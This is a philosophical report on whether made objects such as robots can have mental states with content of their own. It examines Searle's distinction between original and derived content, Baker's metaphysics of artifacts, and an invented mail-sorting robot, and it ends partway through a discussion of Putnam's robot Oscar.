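# Whether an object whose nature depends on its makers' intentions can have mental states of its own

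## Content, minds and made objects: the terms of the question

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether an object that people build for a purpose could have thoughts, beliefs or desires of its own. A clock is a clock partly because somebody meant it to tell the time, and what makes something a robot also depends partly on its makers' intentions. On one common view, it follows that such an object's inner states can be about the world only through the people who built it and use it. Arguments for that view usually go back to John Searle, who denied that running a program is enough for understanding. Lynne Rudder Baker approached made objects through metaphysics, the study of what exists and what kinds of thing there are. She held that a first-person perspective makes something a person, whatever its body is made of and however it came to exist.

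On this subject, Searle writes about meaning and where it comes from, and Baker writes about what a thing is and what would end its existence. An argument from how an object came to exist to what its thoughts can mean involves both topics, so it requires a few terms from each.

### Content

Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, begin by noting that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The content of a state or a sign is what it is about, or what it represents as being so. If you believe that there is milk in the fridge, the content of your belief is that there is milk in the fridge. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives two examples of objects with content: a map of South Bend, Indiana, on which a curving blue stripe stands for the St. Joseph River, and the needle of a fuel gauge, which is about the petrol in the tank. A shopping list with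 "milk, eggs" on it is also about milk and eggs. An empty fridge makes the belief false and a missing street makes the map wrong, but a shopper who comes home with beer has failed to follow the list rather than made it false.

A mental state's having content differs from a dog's having an owner in three ways. First, the object of the state may not exist. People have believed in Poseidon, and Dennett and Haugeland point out that you can want a two-ton diamond even if there has never been one. Second, it matters how the person thinks of the object. Someone who hopes that Jones will marry his sister need not hope that the Mad Strangler will, even if Jones is the Mad Strangler. Third, what a belief is about partly determines which belief it is. A belief about a frog cannot turn into a belief about a house and remain the same belief, whereas a dog can change owners and stay the same dog.

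Philosophers usually call having content "intentionality", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* treats the two as equivalent. The word can be confusing here because makers' intentions also matter. An intention, in the everyday sense of a plan or purpose, is one kind of state that has content, alongside beliefs and desires. Speaks warns that the resemblance between the two words gives intentions no special status.

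### Whose content it is

The ink marks that spell "milk" on a shopping list are about milk only because people who read and write English use them to mean milk. Content of this sort is derived, meaning that a thing has it only because of how others use, interpret or intend that thing.

In *Intentionality*, Ellis imagines finding a slab of rock whose natural markings happen to match the layout of a town. The match is a coincidence, and it would be a stretch to say that the rock represents the town. Then he makes a stencil of the markings and gives it to a friend who is planning a visit, and now the markings do represent the town. The pattern hasn't changed, so resemblance alone cannot explain why the markings now represent the town, and the difference is that Ellis has given them a use.

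Automation does not obviously change this. Dennett and Haugeland describe loading the whole text of an encyclopedia into a computer and turning its index into a system for answering questions. A naive user might think somebody was at the other end. On the ordinary view, the system is still only a tool, and its answers are about Napoleon or Paris because people built it to serve their own curiosity. Dennett and Haugeland say that many people find this line of thought persuasive, but that "it is not really an argument". They are right, because so far it is only a description of what most of us would say about the machine, with no reason given why a machine could never be more than a tool.

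If some content is derived, it is natural to suppose that other content is not, or there would be nothing to derive it from. Original content, which some authors call "intrinsic", is content that a state has without getting it from anyone else's interpretation or intentions. Thoughts are the usual candidates. Franz Brentano, who brought the notion of intentionality into modern philosophy in the nineteenth century, claimed that everything mental has content and that nothing else does. Maps and fuel gauges look like counterexamples to the second claim. As Speaks explains, the best defence is to claim instead that only mental states have *original* content.

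Anyone who makes that retreat must then explain how words and gauges get their content from minds. The best-developed explanation, which covers language, has two steps. First, what a speaker means by an utterance depends on the belief she intends her audience to form by recognising that intention. Second, what an expression means in a community depends on what its speakers mean, or would mean, by using it. Critics object that people also use language in silent thought, with no audience, and that much ordinary talk doesn't involve such elaborate intentions. Speaks nonetheless reports wide but far from universal agreement that some explanation of this general kind will succeed.

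Speaks and Keshet draw the line between original and derived content differently. For Speaks, content is original if we cannot explain it by appeal to something else that has content. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, also requires that the state mean something *for the subject* that has it. He contrasts a person who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" with a thermometer that shows 22°C. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. If the temperature is 15°C, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but we would not call it mistaken, because the reading meant nothing to it.

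The contrast is a good one, but the extra condition may exclude too much. A state could in principle owe its content to no outside interpreter and still not mean anything *for* anybody; perhaps some states of very simple organisms are like that. If original content requires a subject, and only a conscious being can be a subject, then a machine without consciousness cannot have original content, wherever its content comes from. The weaker definition, on which original content is just content that does not come from someone else, leaves open whether such a machine could have it, so it is the better starting point. Some philosophers, including Dennett, deny that even human thoughts have original content.

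### Artifacts, primary kinds and constitution

An artifact is an object that someone makes intentionally to serve some purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* breaks this standard definition into three conditions. The maker must produce the object on purpose, which excludes a woodcarver's shavings. She must modify some material, which excludes a stick thrown for a dog. And she must have a further aim in producing the object, which excludes scraps of paper torn up for no particular reason.

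The category has borderline cases. People who repeatedly walk the same line from kitchen to vegetable garden will wear a path without meaning to, and it may be identical to one that somebody made deliberately. If someone uses a shell from the beach as a paperweight, it is hard to say whether washing it first counts as modifying it. Clocks and robots are not borderline cases. They also belong to the much larger class of things that Baker calls intention-dependent, which could not exist in a world without beings that have beliefs, desires and intentions.

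Baker thinks that every object has a primary kind, which is what the object most fundamentally is. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, adds that a thing cannot lose its primary kind and continue to exist. An artifact's primary kind is usually fixed by its function. A clock is a clock because its function is to tell the time, whether it is made of brass or plastic. Many of the labels we apply to things do not name primary kinds. Baker, in *Human Persons as Social Entities*, gives the example of a physician, who existed before she went to medical school and became a physician there. Person, in Baker's view, is a primary kind, so nobody exists first as something else and later becomes a person, or stops being a person and still exists.

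Constitution is the relation between a thing and what it wholly consists of at a given time. One of Baker's examples is a dollar bill, which a piece of paper comes to constitute when a printer prints it in a certain way, under a certain authority. In *Our Place in Nature*, she holds that a new thing has then come into existence, with causal powers that mere paper lacks. For example, it can be used to buy coffee. In *The Very Idea of Constitution* (2000), a chapter of her book *Persons and Bodies*, she finds the same relation between an octagonal piece of metal and a stop sign, and between a lump of clay and a statue. She places constitution between identity and separate existence, since the bill and the paper are not identical but are also not two objects that just happen to share a location.

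Searle holds that a dollar bill and the piece of paper are one object, which counts as a social object under one description and not under the other. Jansen, in *Unity and Constitution of Social Entities*, sides with Baker and argues that the two are not identical, because the paper can exist without the bill. If an official cancels the bill with a special stamp, Jansen argues, the bill no longer exists but the paper does. Similarly, if the government had abolished the dollar just after the paper came off the production line, the paper would have existed but the bill never would have.

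This is a strong argument if you already accept that "dollar bill" names what something fundamentally is. A defender of Searle could reply that the paper has merely stopped being money, much as a retired physician stops being a physician without ceasing to exist. The argument therefore depends on the notion of a primary kind, and on whether being a dollar bill is more like being a person or having a job. The example is useful for the question about minds because it illustrates a less contentious point, that some paper really is money even though it is money because of what people believe and intend.

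### Three questions about a made thing

People who ask whether a machine "really understands" anything may be asking whether its states have any content at all, whether that content is the machine's own, or whether the machine is conscious. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

The distinction between having content and owning it, which the fuel gauge illustrates, also appears in recent work on chatbots. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, consider a user who asks the chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain and gets the reply "Madrid is the capital of Spain". They argue that the conventions of the language are enough to make the sentence meaningful in the ordinary way and true, without a mind behind it. They set aside the harder question of whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital. *Anthropomorphism in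 the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about an attempt to show that such systems' words have content because the systems produce them by exploiting a mapping between their internal states and the world. Even if the attempt succeeds, it does not show that the systems do this intentionally, so it gives no reason to credit them with mental states.

Consciousness and content may also occur separately. A throbbing pain is clearly a conscious state, but Speaks notes that many philosophers have thought it is not about anything. Others reply that we feel pains *in* a foot or a tooth, so a pain might be about that part of the body. Speaks also lists several theories of what gives an inner state its content. On one, the state has the biological function of being present when something is the case; on another, it varied along with that something while the creature was learning.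 Neither condition includes consciousness, so if either theory is right, a state could have content of its own in a creature that feels nothing.

This report is about the question of ownership and the first-person perspective that Baker puts at the centre of her account of persons. A being has the rudimentary form of this perspective when it is sentient and has states with content from a point of view, as infants and many animals do. The robust form is the ability to think of oneself as oneself, as when someone wonders how she will die. Baker holds that it makes no difference whether such a perspective arose by chance, design or natural selection.

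### A mail-sorting robot

In an invented example, a robot in a sorting office reads the postcodes on letters and drops each one into one of forty bins. A beam of light crosses the mouth of every bin. When something blocks a beam for more than two seconds, the robot's controller enters an inner state, R, which stops the arm from dropping letters into that bin and makes the robot fetch an empty one. The engineers label R "bin full" in the manual.

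That meaning seems to belong to the engineers, who could have written "beam blocked" or "fetch a bin" without changing anything in the robot. Suppose a large envelope gets stuck across the mouth of a nearly empty bin, and the robot goes into R. This is an error if R means "bin full", but not if it means "beam blocked". If only a line in a manual determines which it means, then R has its content in the way the shopping list does, and the robot is no more mistaken about the bin than Keshet's thermometer is about the weather.

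But R also differs from the shopping list, because ink on paper does nothing until somebody reads it, whereas R would go on stopping the arm and fetching bins even if the manual were destroyed and every engineer retired. The dispute is over whether doing that job could ever give R a content that belongs to the robot, or only makes R a cause of things that people find useful.

The answer bears on whether a made thing could be a person. For Baker, even a rudimentary first-person perspective requires consciousness and states with content. The content presumably has to be the being's own, since a point of view that existed only in other people's interpretation of a machine would not be the machine's. So if made things can have only derived content, none of them could be a person, however capable it was. Having content of their own would remove that obstacle, but they would still need to be conscious.

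## The argument that made things have only derived content

If the mail-sorting robot's state R is about full bins only because its engineers decided that it should be, then R is not a thought of the robot's. It is tempting to go further and say the same about every inner state of everything that people build. Those who do so rarely spell out their reasoning, but it seems to go like this:

1. What kind of thing an artifact is depends on its makers' intentions.
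2. So what its inner states are for depends on those intentions too.
3. A state whose function other people assigned has its content only through those people.
4. Content that a state has only through other people is derived.
5. Mental states have original content.

Therefore an artifact has no mental states of its own.

The robot is a mail sorter because the engineers built it to sort mail, and R's function is to flag full bins because they gave it that job. R therefore has its meaning only through people, like a word on a shopping list. A belief that the bin is full would not depend on anyone to give it its content. So R is not a belief, and neither is any other state in the controller.

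The argument has a gap because something "depends" on the makers in steps 1 and 2, but content comes "only" through them in step 3. A car's top speed also depends on its designers' intentions, since they chose the engine, but the speed is still the car's own. The argument needs a reason to think content is different from speed. Its conclusion is also slightly too broad. If some mental states aren't about anything, as many philosophers think of pains, step 5 doesn't apply to them.

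Each part of the argument has critics. Steps 1 and 2, which move from an object's kind to the purposes of its inner states, depend on what makers' intentions determine about an object, which is the subject of the next section. Daniel Dennett accepts that robots have derived content but rejects step 5, because he thinks human thoughts have derived content too. Other philosophers object to steps 2 and 3, arguing that a machine could gain functions nobody assigned, through learning or through keeping itself going. Baker's later work challenges the conclusion, since on her view a person might have thoughts even if her body were an artifact. Her earlier argument that computers cannot act has a similar conclusion to this one, but it is based on the first-person perspective rather than derived content. Some metaphysicians doubt that there are any artifacts for step 1 to describe, or that the thing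 somebody built would be the thing that thinks.

### Where the argument comes from

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, describes one of the most influential arguments against the idea that computers can think. According to this argument, our thoughts have their content intrinsically, whereas a computer's content derives from that of the programmer who designed its program. Nanay attributes the argument to Searle (1980, 1983, 1992). It is equivalent to steps 3 to 5, with the programmer as the maker.

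The earliest of the three is Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle argues that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open, or a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature, because "in artifacts we extend our own intentionality". Our tools serve our purposes, so we naturally describe them in words we use for ourselves. He later adds that whatever content computers appear to have is only in the minds of the people who program and use them. These two remarks are probably the nearest he comes to the numbered argument. But he uses the remark about tools to explain a habit of speech and to show that such talk proves nothing about doors and thermostats. He doesn't use it as a premise about what artifacts could never do.

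The idea of derived content has more to do with language than with machines. Jafarov (2019) explains in *Intentionality and Perception*, a study of Searle's philosophy, that Searle's 1983 book *Intentionality* treats the philosophy of language as a branch of the philosophy of mind. On this view, people's words can represent the world because their mental states already do.

Nine years later, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle distinguished three cases using sentences about thirst. If someone who has drunk nothing all day says "I am thirsty", she reports a real state of hers, which involves a desire to drink. Searle calls the content of that state intrinsic, which is roughly what others call original. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech. The lawn is in a condition in which a person would be thirsty, and Searle calls its apparent content "as-if", which he says is not a kind of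 content at all. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really does mean that the speaker is very thirsty, but the same words might have meant something else, or nothing. Its content is real but derives from French speakers.

Searle's examples of derived content are sentences, maps and pictures. When he mentions thermostats that "perceive", carburettors that "know" when to enrich the mixture and the "memory" of his own computer, he puts them with the lawn. So he would presumably say that "the robot thinks the bin is full" is as-if talk, and that nothing in the robot has that content. The engineers' label, however, could give R a real but derived content, as a convention gives one to a word. In steps 3 and 4, R's content counts as derived, which is more than Searle grants the thermostat.

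Searle defends the distinction between original and as-if content by arguing that without it everything would have a mind. A stone falls as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth, and anything that follows laws of nature behaves as if it were following some rule. He is right that there has to be a distinction, but agreeing about the stone doesn't tell us what to say about a robot, and he admits that he isn't sure what to say about fleas and grasshoppers.

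In *Semantic engines*, his introduction to the collection *Mind Design*, Haugeland (1981) drew much the same distinction as Searle, between original and derivative meaning. Paul Ziff had already argued in 1959 that robots could not have feelings. Jerry Fodor disagreed with Searle about a good deal but thought he was right about artifacts.

In December 1986 the computer scientist John McCarthy (1986) wrote to thank Dennett for a paper called "Evolution, Error and Intentionality". He said he had never heard the phrase "derived intentionality" and asked who had coined it. It isn't clear who did, since Searle's 1980 paper contains the idea but not the phrase, and Haugeland's word was "derivative". The idea mattered to McCarthy because he had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and Searle had quoted the remark and replied that any theory with that consequence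 is false.

### What Searle thought about man-made machines

Searle's 1980 paper is best known for the Chinese room. Its immediate target was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who had written a program that answers questions about short stories, even when the story doesn't state the answers. According to what Searle calls "strong AI", a computer that runs the right program literally understands the story. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside call one batch a "story", another batch "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't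 understand the story either, and that running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system, with its rules and scraps of paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still understand nothing. This answer is not decisive, because anyone who thought the system understood Chinese when it filled a room can still think so when it is inside the man's head.

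We can leave that dispute open for the question about artifacts, though, because in the example Searle himself runs the program. Nobody built him or decided what he is for, so if he fails to understand Chinese, it cannot be because he is an artifact.

Searle also discusses a machine more like the mail sorter. Some people at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and limbs. He replies that he could do the computer's job there too. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some he handed out would move the robot's legs, but he wouldn't know either of these things. So he would deny that the mail sorter has any thoughts about bins. But his reason is that a program accounts for everything the robot does, so he would have to say the same about a robot that had the same program but had come together by accident.

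Near the end of the paper, Searle asks whether an artifact, a man-made machine, could think. He says the answer is obviously yes if people could build one with a nervous system sufficiently like ours: "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects." He allows that other chemical processes might also produce thought. He considers it an empirical question whether Martians think with brains made of different stuff, just as it is an empirical question whether something could photosynthesise without chlorophyll. He also discusses the reply that engineers will one day build devices with whatever causal processes thinking requires. His only objection is that this changes the subject from programs to something else.

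Searle kept to this position. Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, separates the question of whether a machine can think from the question of whether it could think just by running a program. In an interview, he considers man-made machines with no biological components and sees no obstacle in principle to building one that thinks, because human beings are thinking machines. That is a poor reason in this case, since human beings have biological components, but it is clear enough that he does not object to a mind being man-made.

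Searle rejects the conclusion of the argument people associate with him. Suppose a company grows a working nervous system from neurons to sort mail. The nervous system would meet the standard definition of an artifact, and on Searle's view it could think.

A defender of the argument might reply that a nervous system's kind doesn't depend on its makers' intentions, since it is a nervous system whatever anybody wants it for. This may well be true, but then step 1 is false of some artifacts, and the argument no longer covers made things in general.

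### Computation and function as things we assign

Ten years after the Chinese room, Searle made another claim, which looks like better support for the argument. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle (1990) argued that whether something is a computer depends on an observer. Computation is usually defined as operations on symbols such as 0 and 1, but there are no 0s or 1s inside a computer. There may be voltages, and engineers have decided to treat one level as 0 and another as 1. They could have used water pipes or trained pigeons instead. If anything that we can treat as 0s and 1s will do, then some pattern of moving molecules in the wall behind Searle has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, and the wall is running WordStar.

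Searle concedes that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, for instance by requiring the right causal relations between successive states of the program. He thinks a deeper problem would remain, because a physical event is a symbol only if somebody treats it as one. Similarly, he says, we might discover natural objects shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only relative to people who used them or thought of them as chairs.

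Searle distinguishes this argument from his Chinese room argument. In the earlier argument, he assumed that the computer had symbols and argued that symbols alone don't supply meaning. Here he argues that without an observer there are no symbols. In Preston's reconstruction, computation depends on an observer but the content of a mental state does not, so computation can never be enough for content.

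This claim is controversial. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) replies in detail to Searle's arguments for it. White asks how we could tell which descriptive terms depend on an observer, and quotes Endicott's complaint that Searle uses "intrinsic" in an exasperating number of senses. The complaint seems fair. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, intrinsic content is genuine content, as opposed to derived or as-if content. In the address, a feature is intrinsic if it belongs to the physics of a system independently of anyone's interpretation.

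Even if Searle is right about computation, this gives steps 2 and 3 only limited support. Suppose R is a 1 in the controller's memory. On his view, the engineers' conventions make it a 1 and make a 1 in that place mean "bin full". But R is also a pattern of voltages that stops an arm, and no convention makes it do that. The conclusion that all of R's content comes from the engineers needs a further premise, that R could have content only by being a symbol in a computation. Some of Searle's opponents might accept that premise, but he can't, because he thinks brain states have their content through the brain's causal powers. He should therefore leave open what causal powers a circuit has, as opposed to those of the program it runs.

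Searle's address was mainly about brains. He argued that a brain, too, is a computer only relative to somebody who describes it that way. If this showed that a thing's states have only derived content, it would also show that our own states do.

Searle's later account of functions comes closer to step 2. *Screwdriver Philosophy* (Kroes 2003) takes it from Searle's book *The Construction of Social Reality*. A screwdriver's mass and chemical composition don't depend on what anyone thinks of it, but it is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one, or regard it as one. Searle holds that conscious observers and users assign all functions in this way. If so, any function R has is assigned.

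The argument runs into trouble because Searle's account of functions, as Kroes presents it, covers hearts as well as screwdrivers. A heart would pump blood even if nobody had ever thought about hearts, but saying that it is *for* pumping blood presupposes, on this account, that survival is valuable, and we supply that value. The same should be true of brain states. Seeing a lake helps you avoid walking into it, but if Searle is right, your visual experience is *for* this only relative to observers who value your survival. Yet he counts visual experiences as having original content. So the experience would have a function that observers assigned and a content that they didn't, which step 3 rules out. Searle can accept that the functions of a robot's states depend on other people, but he has to deny that their content must therefore depend on other people too.

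Searle also doesn't give makers any special authority. You can turn a screw with a coin, and Searle agrees that this doesn't make the coin a screwdriver. Kroes asks why it doesn't, since the coin has the physical features needed for the job. Answering that its designers meant it to be a coin would require explaining why designers' intentions should count for more than users' intentions, and Kroes finds no explanation in Searle. Defenders of step 1 will have to find one elsewhere.

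### A version that does not rely on Searle

A better argument would leave out kinds of object altogether and start from the possibility of error:

- A. A state can represent something as being so only if it can also be mistaken.
- B. The state's causes and effects do not settle when it is mistaken.
- C. What settles this is what the state is for.
- D. If a state has never had any purpose except those of the people who made or use the machine, then what it is for is up to them.
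- E. So such a state can be mistaken only by their standard, and its content is derived.
- F. A belief has to be capable of being mistaken by a standard that doesn't come from anybody else.

It follows that a machine whose states are all like this has no beliefs.

When the envelope is stuck across a nearly empty bin, R is a mistake if it means "bin full" but not if it means "beam blocked". The events in the robot are the same on either reading, so they cannot settle whether R is a mistake. If only the engineers' purpose favours one reading over the other, then any mistake is a failure to do what they wanted.

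Dennett and Haugeland complained that the ordinary view of a question-answering machine as a mere tool is not really an argument, but this version is one. It also explains why content might differ from top speed. The same car would go just as fast if its designers had wanted a slower one, but if the engineers had wanted the same robot to detect blocked beams, R would no longer be a mistake when the envelope gets stuck.

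The comparison also helps with an ambiguity in the word "derived". Nanay says that a computer's content is derived because the programmer's design explains it. When he discusses human beings and natural selection, however, he points out that an outside explanation may be necessary for derived content but is not sufficient. This seems right in general. A teacher may be the whole explanation of why a pupil believes that seven is prime, but the belief is still the pupil's, because the teacher's wishes don't determine what would count as the pupil's being wrong. The argument from error is about whether what counts as an error depends on someone else's wishes, and step 3 of the original argument did not distinguish this from ordinary causal dependence.

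The new version has drawbacks. Premise C is a substantial theory of content, and anyone who thinks causal connections are enough for content will reject it. Searle would reject it too, because he thinks that functions depend on observers and that the content of a thought does not. The argument also applies to fewer things, because premise D describes a particular history that not every made thing need have. A robot that had spent months adjusting its own threshold for R might be an exception, as might a language model, whose inner states nobody designed one by one.

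In his letter to Dennett, McCarthy challenged premise B. He thought philosophers' examples of machines whose behaviour fits two interpretations are misleading, because such cases are rare and arise only from some symmetry in the problem. He compared interpreting a machine to solving a cryptogram, which is extremely unlikely to have a second sensible solution if its key is much shorter than the message. McCarthy knew of two exceptions, one in French and one in English, both short sentences. A book that was about chemistry in one language and a novel in another seemed to him about as likely as a philosopher dying because all the air molecules happened to rush away from his nose. He concluded that the behaviour of any reasonably elaborate robot will fit only one interpretation.

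R has two readings partly because the mail sorter does so little. Suppose it also had a camera and, after entering R, looked into the bin, pulled out any jammed envelope and cancelled R if there was still room. "Beam blocked" would then be a poor account of R's role, since the sorter would be treating some blocked beams as false alarms. "Bin full" would fit much better, and nobody would need the manual to see that. So McCarthy has a good case against premise B for complicated machines, although he allows that some detail of the interpretation may remain open.

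But having only one interpretation doesn't make a state's content original. A cryptogram usually has one solution, and its content is as clearly derived as a shopping list's, because the message comes from its writer. A defender of the argument can therefore give up premise B for elaborate robots and rely on premise D, arguing that the robot checks for false alarms only because its engineers wanted full bins emptied. But unlike a cryptogram, the robot uses R to correct its own behaviour. The defender still has to explain why a standard that the robot applies to itself should belong to the engineers just because they put it there.

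## What makers' intentions settle about an object

According to steps 1 and 2 of the argument, what an artifact is depends on its makers' intentions, and those intentions determine what its inner states are for. But a planned child also depends on her parents' intentions, and nobody doubts that her beliefs are her own, so the argument needs a stricter kind of dependence.

### Whose intentions?

Baker first defines intention-dependence for concepts. A concept is intention-dependent if it is the concept of an attitude, like believing, desiring or intending, or if its application to anything entails that there are beings with such attitudes. In a 2007 book, which Koslicki quotes in *The Threat of Thinking Things into Existence*, Baker applies the same test to objects. Carrot peelers, driving licences, treaties, debts, baseball games and washing the dishes all meet the definition. A promise meets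 it too, but the sounds you make in promising don't, since those sounds could occur in a world without minds.

The definition doesn't specify whose attitudes a thing must depend on, so they need not be somebody else's. Believing and desiring are on the list. If the last person on earth wants a drink of water, her wanting is intention-dependent in Baker's sense, and so is her walk to the well, although there is nobody else for them to depend on. Similarly, if the mail-sorting robot did believe that a bin was full, the belief would be intention-dependent just because it was a belief, and we would learn nothing from that about the engineers.

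So a robot's states need not be second-hand just because they depend on intentions. An argument that they are second-hand needs a narrower notion, dependence on other people's intentions, which Baker's account of artifacts provides.

### Hammers and malfunctions

Baker focuses mainly on technical artifacts, her term for the material things we produce to reach practical goals. Each has an intended function. Her example is a hammer, made of a wooden handle, a wooden wedge and a steel head. These parts come to constitute a hammer when they have the right shapes and someone intends them for pounding, and without that intention no hammer would exist.

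However, much about the hammer doesn't depend on its maker's intention. Baker says that the hammer is worth 20 euros because it is a hammer, but weighs half a kilogram only because the wood and steel do. Its weight is a borrowed property. A maker who wants a heavier hammer has to use heavier steel, because intending the hammer to be heavier won't change its weight. The argument about minds works only if the content of a robot's states is more like the hammer's price than its weight, and we can't tell which it is like just from the fact that the robot is an artifact.

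Baker's account of malfunction may seem to offer a way to decide. On her provisional definition, an artifact malfunctions when a competent operator tries to use it for its intended function, in the conditions it was designed for, and it fails to perform that function. The function also has to be physically possible. A car with no petrol in it hasn't malfunctioned, and neither has an amulet that fails to harm its owner's enemies. Baker calls a malfunction a kind of error, and the standard for that error is the makers'. When a large envelope gets stuck and the mail sorter enters R beside a nearly empty bin, the sorter malfunctions if the engineers designed it for post that includes large envelopes, but not if they designed it only for small letters.

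But a malfunction is different from a false belief. Someone who thinks a closed shop is open because the owner forgot to update its website has a false belief, though nothing in her has broken down. A thermometer stuck at 22°C has broken down, even if the room happens to be at 22°C and the reading is right. Baker's definition also requires an operator, but a person can be wrong about a shop without anyone operating her.

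So makers could completely settle whether a machine is working properly without settling whether any of its states is true. A defender of the argument may answer that R has no truth or falsity except what the engineers gave it. That may be true, but the argument was supposed to prove it.

### Existence, kind, function and content

A maker's intentions might settle whether an object exists, what kind of thing it is, what it is for, and what each of its inner states is about. The argument depends on an unjustified step from the first three to the last.

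An object's existence is the easiest to separate from the other things its makers' intentions can settle. Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, points out that a carpenter's chair wouldn't exist if her great-grandparents hadn't decided to have a child, but their decision has nothing to do with its being a chair. He also notes that an oak may exist partly because someone planted an acorn on purpose, though her intention is no part of what it is to be an oak. Likewise, a planned child exists partly because of her parents' intention, but that intention is no part of what it is to be a child or to have beliefs.

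Kinds are harder, because an intention to make a chair, unlike an intention to plant an acorn, does seem to be part of what makes the result a chair. Juvshik calls this constitutive dependence, as opposed to the merely causal dependence of the oak. But it doesn't settle which of an object's properties depend on its maker's intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a condition Risto Hilpinen proposed in 1992, that an artifact's existence and "some of the properties" it has depend on its author's intention to make a certain kind of thing. Weight isn't one of those properties, so a defender has to show that content is.

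People can change R's derived content without changing what kind of object the machine is. The engineers might agree that from tomorrow R will stand for "the boss has gone home". R would then have a new derived content, but the machine would still be a mail sorter.

That leaves function, where the argument looks strongest because the engineers gave a job to R in particular as well as to the whole machine. But a state can have an assigned job without getting its content from that job. Suppose a salesman persuades you that a car is safe so that you will buy it. The content of your belief is that the car is safe, although he gave you the belief to make a sale. If you buy the car and the brakes fail, your belief is false even though it served his purpose.

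The defender can fairly reply that you could form this belief only because you already had thoughts about cars and safety, whereas the mail sorter had nothing similar before the engineers started work.

But that depends on whether the sorter has any other source of content, which we can't tell from the fact that people made it for a purpose. To draw a conclusion about content from an artifact's existence, kind and function, we must also assume that its states can be about something only because of what its makers or users want them for.

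### How much an intention can fix

Even the claim that makers settle an artifact's kind is controversial. Baker, Amie Thomasson and Simon Evnine all hold that what an artifact is depends on the intentions of whoever originally made, invented or designed it. Koslicki (2018) argues in *Artifacts* that all three exaggerate how much human intentions can create and how finely they can discriminate.

In one example from *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, Koslicki (2023) asks us to suppose that Alexander Graham Bell meant the telephone as an aid for people with poor hearing, and that later users treated it as a way of talking over long distances. If the inventor's intention settles what the thing is, all our telephones are hearing aids. You could avoid this conclusion by saying that Bell's real intention was more general, to build something that turns sound into electronic signals.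 Koslicki replies that this misdescribes his intention, which in the story was more specific.

She also discusses a baker who sets out to make twelve cookies. The baker has one intention for the whole batch, so her intention can't be what distinguishes one cookie from another. Something similar could be true of a machine if its engineers had a purpose for the controller as a whole but none for most of its thousands of states.

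The telephone example gives only limited support to the idea that a robot could have mental states of its own, because even if users can overrule makers about what a thing is, R could still get its content from people. Koslicki also claims that sometimes neither makers nor users are a reliable guide to what an artifact is, and that we should pay more attention to the object. This claim is more promising for the robot.

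Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, argues that the way artifacts depend on us rules out some kinds of ignorance and error about them. On her view, as Koslicki explains it, the inventor of a new kind of artifact can't be wrong about what it takes to be one, just as parents who name a child can't be wrong about the child's name. The inventor can still fail to build one, and may not notice that she has failed. The comparison with parents is a good one, but it doesn't help the defender, because parents can still be very wrong about what their child is thinking.

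Other critics think that Baker makes it too easy to create things. Dean Zimmerman objects that, on her view, a piece of driftwood becomes a coffee table if you brush it off and bring it indoors. He doubts that this brings anything new into existence. If it did, he suggests, we might also have to say that the president of the United States is an object distinct from each person who holds the office, one that would last for centuries and jump several feet at every inauguration.

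Baker replies that thinking alone does not bring a new object into existence. She imagines looking at some driftwood, making up the word "bonangle" and declaring the driftwood to be one. No bonangle comes into existence, because our conventions and practices have no place for bonangles. We do have practices for tables, which is why suitable driftwood can become one. Koslicki points out that existing practices can't be all that matters, since people invent new kinds of thing, and there was once no practice of using airliners. Baker agrees that new kinds keep appearing, and admits that she has no theory of which kinds are primary. Her reply is therefore plausible about the bonangle but gives no general rule for such cases. Still, if she is right, a maker's intention is never enough by itself even to settle what kind of thing an object is.

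Juvshik argues that something belongs to an artifact kind only if somebody successfully carried out an intention to make a thing of that kind. One apparent counterexample is a car that forms by chance from swamp gas and is exactly like his 2006 Honda Civic. Juvshik thinks our intuitions about such remote cases are unreliable, so they can't show that it would be a real car. Other apparent counterexamples are a loaf of bread that someone makes through clumsiness and goods produced by an automated factory. He argues that these cases do involve an intention to make the thing, though not where we would expect to find it.

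Even if Juvshik is right about all of these cases, step 2 doesn't follow. His thesis gives a necessary condition for being an artifact of some kind and doesn't cover the artifact's parts or states. It also concerns past intentions, since a chair can outlive its maker and remain a chair. The people who set up an automated production line may have had the intention that makes each product a mail sorter, but they needn't have had intentions about every state each sorter would ever be in.

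### Putnam's robot

In *"The Feeling of Robots" Debate*, Okamoto (2018) revisits Paul Ziff's 1959 argument about the feelings of robots and Ziff's dispute with J. J. C. Smart over it. Okamoto notes that the argument didn't rely on any particular technology, so progress in robotics doesn't refute it.

Hilary Putnam joined the argument a few years later with *Robots* (1964), in which he imagines a robot called Oscar who obeys the same psychological laws as humans. Oscar's internal parts may be quite unlike neurons, but his states are related to one another, to what he perceives and to what he does in the same way as ours. Putnam asks whether Oscar is conscious, meaning whether Oscar has feelings, thoughts, attitudes and character traits, so the question covers most mental states.

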